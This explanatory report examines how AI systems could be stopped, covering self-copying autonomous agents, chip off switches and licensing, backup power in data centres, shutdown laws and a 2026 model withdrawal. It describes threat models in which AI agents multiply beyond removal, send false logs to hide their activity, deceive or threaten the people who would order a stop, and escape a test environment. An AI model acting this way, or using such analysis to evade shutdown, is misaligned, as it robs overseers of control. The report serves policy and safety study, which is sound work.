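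Hu and colleagues observe that these agents have no kill switch by default, and that adding one would defeat the purpose by putting a person back in control. But a person could be given the power to freeze an agent without the power to spend its funds or rewrite its program. They could not rob its investors, although they could demand a bribe to unfreeze it. One interviewee suggested giving this power to a group that signs jointly. Spore.fun's developers chose an automatic stop, which shuts an agent down if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. That removes unpopular agents, but a harmful one that makes money for its investors would keep running.

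Calling these agents unstoppable also overstates what the hardware can do. A sealed chip protects a program's contents but not its electricity supply, so the machine's owner can still switch it off. Three of the interviewees thought people could deactivate an agent by withdrawing the outside services it relies on, such as data feeds. The seal is also imperfect, as academic researchers showed in October 2025 that someone with physical access could extract secret keys from such chips with equipment costing less than $1,000.

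To survive losing one machine, an agent would have to pay for other machines and copy itself to them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At the first, a person pays the bills and can shut the agent down by closing its account. At the second, the agent's expected income covers its costs, but it still depends on one host. At the third, it starts new copies faster than others can remove them. At the fourth, it also rewrites its own methods when conditions change.

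The third level is a race like the one at Utah. Suppose each copy starts another every eight hours on average, hosts find and remove each copy after twelve hours on average, and both happen at random. The number of copies then doubles about every 17 hours. If there is only one copy to begin with, its line still has a two in three chance of dying out, because hosts may remove the copy before it multiplies. With ten copies, the chance that every line dies out is (2/3)¹⁰, or under 2 per cent. Hosts therefore have a far better chance of removing every copy if they act early. If they cut the average time to removal below eight hours, the copies will eventually disappear however many there are.

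Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed. One obstacle was that an agent would have to earn enough to support itself, and they cite a test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects to a professional standard. That result dates from 2025 and agents have improved quickly since, so it is a poor guide to how large the obstacle is now. An agent would also need only one way to make money, which might be fraud.

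Qu and colleagues respond to the objection that cloud companies and governments will shut such agents down. They argue that central control affects how common the agents are, not whether they exist. This is true, but the agents' harm depends largely on how common they are, and hosts don't have to prevent every agent from starting in order to remove copies faster than they multiply.

Cutting off agents' money may be another way to stop them. Qu and colleagues expect early developers to get paid by sharing a wallet with their agents or taking a cut of the profits. A developer who shares the wallet can halt the agents by emptying it. If an agent controls its own wallet, nobody can disable that wallet through the blockchain's basic rules, but someone may still be able to freeze the tokens inside. The companies that issue the main dollar-backed tokens have kept administrator keys that let them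 freeze the tokens at any address, so they could cut off an agent's funds even if nobody could reach the agent itself.

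## The dispute over remote off switches in AI chips

Companies train and run the largest AI models on specialised processors, mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia and the US government have little control over a GPU after its sale, even if smugglers take it to a country barred by US export rules. A remote off switch would let someone halt the chip from another location. Its supporters mainly want to make smuggled and stolen chips useless, though some also want governments to be able to stop dangerous AI projects. Hardening would then protect the switch from the chip's owner, even though the owner of almost any other machine would be its legitimate operator.

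### Commands, location checks and permits

The simplest switch is a disable command, a signed message that tells the chip to stop. Like a recall order sent to a jammed drone, the message may never arrive. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place if its holder has shielded it and kept it off the internet.

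A location check makes the chip prove where it is. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed computer chips, outlined one in a 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. A trusted module at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge, and the chip answers using a key stored inside it. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a module in Singapore. Smugglers can add to this minimum delay but cannot reduce it. The check only reports a location, so blocking a smuggled chip also requires a lock.

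Under offline licensing, the chip slows or stops unless it receives a fresh signed permit, called a licence.

| Design | How someone could wrongly stop the chip | How an owner could keep it running |
|---|---|---|
| Disable command | Steal the key that signs the command | Cut the chip's connection |
| Location check with a lock | Block or delay the check | Extract the chip's key and answer from a permitted place |
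| Offline licensing | Keep new licences from reaching the owner | Stockpile licences, forge them or tamper with the chip |

### How offline licensing works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that a maker could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. A regulator holds a private key, a secret number for signing licences. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can check signatures but not produce them, so taking the chip apart would not help a thief forge a licence. Each chip also has an identity number that is very hard to change.

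The owner sends the regulator these identity numbers, by email if the chips are offline. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, the licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

When the chip starts, it checks that the licence contains the chip's identity number and a genuine signature, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used. It records the number so that nobody can use the licence twice, then adds the licence's allowance to a meter that counts down while the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it displays an error message and does not compute.

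A regulator can therefore stop a chip by not renewing its licence, and shielding the chip from the internet no longer helps its holder. But this method is slow. Suppose that licences last a week, chips renew at random times and nobody holds spares. Two days after the regulator stops signing, about 29 per cent of the chips have halted, and the last one halts on the seventh day. An attacker who disables the regulator's servers for two days stops the same 29 per cent. If every owner may keep one spare licence, a two-day attack stops no chips, but a deliberate halt takes up to two weeks. Neither arrangement would be much use in an emergency that lasts hours.

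Spare licences also let owners build up a stockpile. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. The chip may have only a few tens or hundreds of unused bits for a secure record of used licences. If each licence takes one bit, 100 bits cover less than two years of weekly licences. The maker could make each licence last longer, which would further delay a shutdown, or have the chip generate a random number for each request and accept only a licence signed for that number.

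Firmware offers little protection against someone with a laboratory who can tamper with the meter or force errors in the circuits. Petrie's 2025 design therefore puts thousands of "security blocks" into the chip itself. Each block does a small but necessary job, such as routing data, but only if it has its own licence. An attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

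The formula for spare copies also gives the risk that an honest owner's chip will fail. If the chip needs all 10,000 blocks and each has a yearly probability f of wrongly shutting down, the chip's yearly probability of failure is 1 − (1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10,000f. To keep that below one in a thousand, f must be below one in ten million. Designers could let the chip tolerate some dead blocks, but an attacker would then have fewer to defeat.

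### Who would hold the power to stop

Owners can already switch off their own chips, so a switch that only they control would help after a theft but would not restrain an owner who misuses the chips.

If a chip runs only firmware signed by its maker, the maker can add an off switch through a signed update. Somebody still has to install the update, and Petrie suggests that governments could require installation by law, or that makers could make it a condition of the warranty. But Petrie would not let makers decide who gets a licence, because they would want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer.

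Most proposals give that decision to governments. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "pause button" for governments or an international body. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) instead proposes that chips periodically request authorization from the compute provider, as a supplement to export controls. It acknowledges that such features would not be perfectly secure.

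Petrie also considers requiring several regulators to sign each licence, so that one stolen key is useless. If three governments hold keys and all must sign, a thief needs all three keys to forge a licence, but any one government can halt every chip by refusing to sign. If two signatures are enough, a thief needs only two keys, and two governments must refuse to sign to halt the chips. A government that worries more about rivals halting the chips than about smugglers forging licences should prefer the two-signature rule.

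### Nvidia's case against a switch

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it sells there. The summons followed Washington's decision to lift its export restrictions on the chip, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. A news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) says the regulator cited American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the claim.

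The regulator may have had remarks like Foster's in mind. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Foster said that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. These statements about tracking do not show that anybody could switch off an H20.

In August, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers" and a single point of failure in chips that also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. The post compares a chip with such a switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote wipe, but regards a hardwired switch as a permanent flaw.

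The worry about stolen keys is well founded. In 2022 a gang called Lapsus$ stole two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign software, and criminals then used them to make malicious programs look genuine. The certificates did not control Nvidia's chips, but the theft shows that a large technology company can fail to protect a signing key.

Nvidia's historical example, the Clipper chip, is weaker. The US government introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt phone calls, and kept a copy of each chip's key for investigators. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T found its best-known flaw, which let users keep the encryption and evade the government's access but did not let outsiders listen in. Clipper is therefore better evidence that owners will get around a built-in control than that attackers will seize it.

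### The reply from supporters of hardware controls

Reber's post is most persuasive about *secret* back doors, but supporters of licensing propose a mechanism that is public and narrow. The licence in Petrie's first design has room for only two numbers and an allowance, so it cannot carry a command to copy data or alter a calculation. Petrie's security blocks hold no secret that an attacker could extract, and Petrie aims to prevent anyone from using them to leak data or block legitimate work. Inspectors would audit the design, then take apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes.

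Some proposals are broader. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. The processor could check claims about how the owner uses the chip without revealing the owner's data, and optionally enforce a set of rules. A processor that can enforce many rules is more useful for a treaty than a meter, but it is also harder to inspect and gives an intruder more to exploit. According to the paper, early versions may have to compromise on security.

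Outside inspection would also be a change from current practice. Security researchers interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) thought hardware companies rarely ask leading laboratories to stress-test their products. One said it was very difficult to persuade those companies to give up performance for security. Because the same chip both runs the computations and enforces the restrictions on them, fixing a weakness in the enforcement mechanism can delay the whole product.

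### The car dealer's off switch in Texas

Nvidia's comparison with a car dealer has a real counterpart. Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, fitted the cars it sold on credit with a small box that could stop the engine from starting or sound the horn. Staff sent the commands through a website when a customer fell behind on payments. In early 2010, more than 100 customers had cars that would not start or horns that would not stop. That March, *Wired* reported that police had arrested a recently laid-off employee. The dealership had closed this person's account, but the intruder used a colleague's login and worked through a list of about 1,100 customers. The trouble ended when the dealership reset its staff's passwords.

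The case supports Nvidia on one important point. A switch that can only turn a machine off is still dangerous when the shutdown itself causes the harm. The box could not steer the car or stop it while it was moving, but it was still abused.

The dealership's system was also badly protected, as one stolen password gave access to every car and nobody had to approve an order. Supporters of hardware controls could fairly say that they propose something better. Offline licensing in particular would have defeated this attack. A thief with the signing key can only issue more licences, which keep chips running. To stop chips, the thief would have to destroy every copy of the key or cut owners off from the regulator until their licences ran out. Petrie therefore recommends keeping backups of the key in several places and issuing licences that last for days, which leaves time to deliver new ones by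 satellite or even by hand.

In 2004 and 2005 intruders listened to about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister's. The network's switches contained wiretapping functions meant for the police. Vodafone had not bought the companion software for authorising and recording wiretaps, but the intruders installed a hidden program that used the functions directly. An off switch that can only count down and halt a chip would be safer in one respect, because it would give intruders no calls to copy. But the checks on who could order a wiretap were in a separate product from the functions that carried it out, and a chip would have the same weakness if its meter relied on another component to check licences.

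None of these safeguards prevents the rightful holder of the key from disabling the chips. A government could withhold licences from a foreign hospital or a rival's laboratories during a trade dispute, and the mechanism would be working as designed. Inspection can show a Chinese buyer that hackers cannot stop the chips, but the buyer would still have no assurance that the US government will not stop them.

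### Where the Chip Security Act stands

A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As drafted, the bill would require a way to track advanced chips, through inspections, statements by companies or a signal that reports a chip's location when it comes online. It would not require an off switch, but a news report on Slashdot, *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, noted that the bill leaves room for later measures, including remote kill switches.

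In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's account that Nvidia's representatives told him in private talks that of course they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

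The Chip Security Act was still not law on 4 December 2026. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip-export bills in November, when Republicans wanted to add restrictions to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three bills. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Because more than three bills were in contention, the Chip Security Act may not be among those attached.

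Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would bring the dispute over off switches before Congress. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would be checked before the chip could connect.

### What companies have built so far

Location tracking for AI chips is already in use. In December 2025, APH Networks' *Nvidia Develops Location Tech for Blackwell Chips* described software that would use Nvidia's servers to show customers which country their chips were in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that this tool, Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and would become compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that the wider compliance programme is a shift from Nvidia's past opposition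 to tighter controls. Nvidia's announcement describes a way to verify a chip's identity and location for government audits, but it does not describe a way to shut the chip down.

Both of Petrie's off switches are designs on paper. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware version would take about three months to demonstrate and six to make robust, but acknowledged that the details of the chips were not public.

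The closest thing to a field test is a limit that Nvidia put on its own products. In February 2021 it began selling a graphics card that detected cryptocurrency mining and roughly halved its speed, so that more cards would go to gamers. Nvidia said that a secure exchange between the card, its firmware and its driver would keep anyone from removing the limit. Within weeks the company accidentally released a test driver that removed it on some machines, and in 2022 makers of mining software found a way to restore full speed.

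Petrie expects licensing to be simpler to build because the chip only has to count cycles, not recognise what the owner is doing. But Petrie warns that if a single firmware release is flawed, owners could keep using it indefinitely on chips they never update. Miners stood to gain a few hundred dollars a card from breaking Nvidia's limit, while a smuggler with 10,000 AI chips at $30,000 each would have $300 million at stake.

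## Shutting down AI in data centres built to survive power cuts

No AI chip on sale is known to have a remote off switch, so people who want a last resort against a dangerous AI system often suggest cutting off its electricity. But large models run in data centres, which their owners build to keep running through power cuts. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that American authorities could not legally cut the power fast enough, and that backup power might keep the system running even if they did. Yet four months earlier Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had withdrawn two of its models from all users within hours of a government order, without cutting the power.

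### How a data centre keeps running

A computer stops if its power fails for even a fraction of a second, and a diesel generator takes several seconds to start. Data centres cover those seconds with an uninterruptible power supply, usually a bank of batteries that takes over at once. The January 2025 *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the main types. A centralised battery system typically supplies a block of 2 to 5 megawatts. Some owners instead put small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in each rack. In a third design, a flywheel keeps a generator turning while a clutch connects and starts a diesel engine.

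When a data centre loses grid power, its batteries only have to last until the generators are running. The generators can then run for as long as they have fuel, and owners commonly store enough for a day or more. A site that draws 100 megawatts burns roughly 25,000 litres of diesel an hour, so it would eventually run out if an authority also stopped the tanker deliveries. Some new AI sites generate most of their own electricity with gas turbines, so cutting their grid connection would have even less effect.

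Owners duplicate almost everything else too. A large site may have two grid feeds, and two sets of cables to each rack so that technicians can repair one set without stopping anything. Several telecommunications companies bring in optical fibre along different routes. Software spreads the work over many buildings and, if one fails, sends users' requests to the others. This is easy with an AI model because any copy can answer any request.

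Backup power defeats attempts to stop the computers from outside, such as a utility opening a switch at a substation. It hinders people inside much less, because they can shut down the generators and batteries as well. Some computer rooms have an emergency power-off button that cuts the mains and the batteries together, mainly to protect firefighters. Owners often dislike these buttons because pressing one by mistake shuts down the whole room.

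### When Virginia's data centres left the grid

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running without their grid connection. Virginia, which has an exceptional concentration of data centres, has had at least three such events.

The first was on 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrestor, which protects a power line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line at about 7 p.m. Automatic equipment at each end switched the line back on three times in case the fault had cleared. The fault remained, and the area's voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for no more than 66 milliseconds. Many data centres count such dips. According to NERC, a typical setting moves a site to its own power after three dips in a minute and keeps it there until somebody switches it back by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did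 not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, though the utility's equipment had not disconnected any of it.

*A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that about 70 data centres were involved in that event. In February 2025 another line malfunctioned, and roughly 40 data centres switched to backup power at the same time. They had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes.

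The largest event came on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026) describes it in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, written for PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States. A wire pulled free of its sleeve on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the sleeve overheat. Data centres began switching to backup power, and the sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, which made more of them switch. In all, about 3,800 megawatts of demand left the grid, and the customers moved back within 30 minutes. Power Magazine describes the switch as "a clean success" from the point of view of each building.

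These events are strong evidence that backup power takes over at once and can run a large site for hours. They provide little evidence about outages lasting days, when fuel supplies and generator wear would start to matter, and nobody in Virginia was trying to switch the computers off. They do weaken the objection that deliberately cutting power to a data centre might endanger the grid by suddenly removing a huge customer. PJM lost 3,800 megawatts of demand without harm to its wider system, so it could presumably handle the loss of one data centre.

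The US government can already take data centres off the grid when electricity is short. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that during that summer's heat waves the Energy Department issued emergency orders letting grid operators push data centres onto their own generators. The grid operator PJM alone had received six of these orders since May. Data centres can tolerate them because their computers keep running, but for the same reason such orders would do little to stop a dangerous AI system.

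### The Brown paper's six steps

Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six steps, because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It holds accounts or passwords that no human knows about |
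| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force its disconnection from the internet | Network companies, internet exchanges, the data centre's landlord | One missed route is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
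| 6. Disconnect the building from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

The spare-copies formula also applies to the fifth step. If a building has five network connections, each from a different company, and each company has a 90 per cent chance of complying within the hour, the chance of cutting all five in that time is only 59 per cent.

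Colgan and colleagues explain why the five steps before the last could all fail together. The early steps can fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the system has turned the developer's own monitoring and passwords against it, or because nobody can agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A capable AI system could cause all of these failures by deceiving or threatening the people who would otherwise order a stop. If each step had a one in five chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all five would fail about once in 3,000 cases, but that estimate is too low when an adversary can arrange the failures.

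The paper bases its case on a scenario more modest than an emergency that threatens civilisation, in which officials might quickly override legal obstacles. A medium-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer that licensed the model has no control over the adapted agent or the machines.

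In this example, the least harmful way to shut down the AI is still to have the data centre's staff switch off the firm's rented racks. Cutting the building's grid connection would affect every other tenant too, and it wouldn't shut down any of the racks if the backup power worked. A grid cut is worth considering only if the staff refuse or nobody can reach them.

### What could defeat an order to cut the power

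Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes, which include the difficulty of finding the machines, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

Finding the machines is hard because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the few that could have trained it. A list of sites and their operators would help, and NERC has drafted rules to keep the grid stable that would create part of one. According to Wharton, the draft would register the owners and operators of computing sites that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more. This would leave out many sites. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate points where data centres dropped off the grid in July 2024, with losses at each ranging from 2 to 85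 megawatts.

According to the white paper, as summarised in Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), the main obstacle is legal. Grid rules make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or a computing facility whose activity could harm people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved refuse to act, the realistic option is to seek a court order. A judge might well grant one eventually, but the agent may have copied itself elsewhere by then. In the earlier example of self-copying agents, the number of copies doubled about every 17 hours. At that rate, ten copies would become nearly 190 during a three-day wait for a court order.

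Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Cutting the power, their last step, is therefore useful only against a system that has defeated the first five steps but cannot move. That may be a narrow range of systems, and it will shrink as agents get better at renting computers for themselves. Their more lasting contribution is to criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

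*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a November article from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, pays more attention to how to carry out a shutdown. It arranges the options by the level at which somebody intervenes, from the chips and buildings up to the networks and software that let an AI system act. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with technical control over the switch, which may not be the company that made the model. The owner can act narrowly or broadly at each level. On a network, it can block one internet address or many, and in a data centre, it can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

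Somebody inside the building can cut power to a single rack, whereas a utility can usually cut off only the whole site. Feldgoise and colleagues propose matching the action to the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model through an ordinary account, the company can block the account or the address. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader actions at once, by organisations that have never worked together. Before giving an order, officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive action that would stop it, who controls that action and how to reach them, and how to confirm that it worked.

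### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The same underlying model, with some safeguards removed, was available as Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and run infrastructure. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez, who recounts the episode, cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

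Redundancy was not an obstacle, because every user reached the models through a service that Anthropic controlled and could close, no matter how many copies were running or in how many buildings. This is the central switch described earlier for spare copies. The order had to reach only one company, and the data centres could keep running other work.

It was also an easy case. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, knew where its models were running, and faced no resistance from them. The company had to stop people from using a service, which is simpler than stopping an agent that already has passwords and tasks of its own. The episode shows that the Brown paper's third step can work quickly when the developer cooperates. It doesn't show whether the later steps, which are meant for cases where the developer will not or cannot act, would work.

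The quick shutdown cut off American users as well, although the measure was aimed at foreign nationals, and the public had no access to Fable 5 until 1 July. The government cited a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It restored access in stages after training a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method. If Anthropic was right about the danger, nearly three weeks without the model was a large loss for a small benefit, but the government disclosed no specific finding that would let outsiders judge.

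Companies may not often do this unprompted. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, who says "the incentives are just not aligned" for using such a switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown loses the company business and helps its competitors.

### Copies on other people's machines

Vermeer told Hall that cutting off an AI locally is probably "technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable, but that doing so worldwide would be almost impossible. The difference comes from who controls the machines. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run it.

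| Where the model runs | Who can halt it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own or rented servers | The developer | The developer refuses, or has lost control of its systems |
| A customer's servers, under licence | The customer or its data centre | The developer has no access to the machines |
| Machines of people who downloaded the weights | Each of those people | Nobody has a complete list of them |
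| Machines that the agent or a thief copied it to | Whoever hosts each copy | The copies may be hidden, abroad or multiplying |

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, 1,000 people download them, and the developer later finds a serious danger and asks everyone to stop. If each person has a 99 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all of them do is about one in 23,000. The request would still be worth making, since it would remove about 990 of the copies. But it would almost certainly fail to eliminate every copy, which a company hosting the only copies could expect to do.

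*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts incidents by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For the impossible ones, it recommends investing in resilience immediately, to restrict what an uncontrolled system could attack. A single uncontrolled copy in a known foreign data centre would presumably fall into the costly group, because diplomacy or a cooperative owner might still stop it. Thousands of hidden copies would probably be impossible to regain control of, and a better shutdown switch at the developer's headquarters would make no difference.

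### Bills, orders and a refusal

After OpenAI agents got out of a test environment in July 2026, American politicians proposed several measures for stopping AI systems. Congressman Ted Lieu and others introduced the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act late that month. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. It was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall.

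McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, describes two further bills in the House of Representatives. The Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September would have NIST develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents. On 24 September, congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act. Feldgoise and colleagues list a Senate bill, S.5417, among the proposals to require kill switches. They note that some proposals would also let government officials order their use.

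California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance work on a kill switch. An executive order can direct state agencies to prepare such a scheme, but it usually cannot impose the duties on private companies that a statute could.

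The British government refused calls for a kill switch that same month. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports the refusal and the argument in its headline that a country holding back would still face superintelligent systems built in the United States. This is a reasonable argument against expecting a British switch to control American models, but a weaker one against having any switch at all, because data centres in Britain also run models and a British authority could order their operators to stop.

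The European Union's AI Act deals with stopping and hardening in consecutive articles, whose duties do not yet apply. Article 14 contains the stop-button rule, meant for the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system. Article 15 requires such systems to resist outsiders who try to alter how they work and to withstand errors and faults, for which it suggests redundancy and backup plans. "High-risk" covers particular uses, such as screening job applicants, so a general chatbot is not covered merely because it is powerful.

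A designer has to satisfy both Article 14 and Article 15 of the AI Act in the same system. A stop button that anyone on the network can press meets Article 14 but exposes the system to the outsiders Article 15 is meant to guard against. Strict login checks and backup copies that restart automatically help with Article 15 but may prevent the button from working. The Act has no rule for settling this conflict. The industrial standards for chemical plants state that security measures must not disable essential functions, but the Act has no equivalent provision.

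### How a company would know that an order is genuine

Any law that lets officials order a shutdown creates a risk that impostors will forge an order. A forged order could cut millions of people off from a service, which a competitor or a hostile state might want to do. The law therefore needs to provide a way for the recipient to authenticate an order by checking that it comes from the person it names.

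Article 14 of the EU Act refers to the people assigned to oversight and Article 15 to unauthorised third parties, but neither says how a system should tell them apart. McEachran's and Hall's accounts of the American bills describe what developers must be able to do but mention no procedure for verifying an order. Feldgoise and colleagues ask how officials would find the right company and confirm that an action had worked, but not how the company would confirm that it was dealing with officials. This gap is consistent with the Brown paper's criticism that current proposals neglect implementation.

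For a hosted model, the gap is probably easy to fill. A company with 90 minutes to comply has time to phone the government department on a number it already holds. If it acts first and checks afterwards, as the railway staff in Taiwan did, it can restore the service as soon as it discovers a forgery. The gap is harder to fill for a data centre, because its staff may never have dealt with the officials who send the order, and an abrupt halt could harm a hospital whose records are in the same building. The staff would have good reason to hesitate, and the delay would give an agent that is copying itself time to make more copies.

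Authentication also doesn't establish that the official who sent an order had the power to give it. The June directive was genuine, but according to Perez the government has not published it or stated its legal basis. The president had signed an executive order on AI a week earlier, but it does not specify who may halt a deployed model. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. If Congress named one office that could issue such orders, companies would know whose signature to check and what that office could order.

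### Perez's survey of incidents and laws

Perez found no stop in about 80 per cent of 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently. Perez had fixed the coding protocol in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the categories to get a welcome answer.

The 80 per cent figure still needs some caution. Two language models may have learned from much the same text and so make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two people with different training. Collections of incidents also tend to miss successful stops, because there may be nothing to report when somebody halts a system before it does harm. If there were one unrecorded early stop for every stopped incident in the data, the share without a stop would fall from 80 per cent to about 67 per cent. That would still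 be a large majority, so the general finding is more reliable than the exact number.

Many of the incidents also have little to do with data centres. A false article or a biased decision does harm when somebody reads it or acts on it, and switching off the model afterwards wouldn't undo that harm. The percentage therefore doesn't measure the chance that an attempt to stop a dangerous agent would fail.

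Perez examined forty statutes and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. One law Perez discusses, a Korean statute on intelligent information services, provides for their "emergency shutdown". American states mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, and do not give anyone the power to interrupt a running system.

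Perez wants a duty to maintain the ability to stop agentic systems at every site where they can be halted, and an emergency power to order infrastructure-level stops. The emergency power would fill part of the legal gap that Colgan and colleagues describe. An order would only be effective if it bound the data centre's operator as well as the electricity company, because only the operator can quickly shut off the batteries and generators.

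None of the forty instruments gives a complete account of how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again. Restart conditions affect whether people are willing to order a stop. An official who knows that a model can return once its maker has fixed a specific fault, as Fable 5 did, will find it easier to act on incomplete evidence than one who fears closing a business indefinitely.

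## AI models trained to resist manipulation and accept shutdown

A company that uses an AI model as an agent gives it passwords and tools and exposes it to messages from strangers. Some of those strangers will pose as the operator or hide instructions in a web page, and a thief may copy the model's weights and run it elsewhere. Developers therefore train models to refuse such people, but they also want models to accept correction or shutdown by a legitimate operator. The same training produces both behaviors, and a model that has learned to doubt orders may also doubt genuine ones.

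### What a shutdown button does to an agent's incentives

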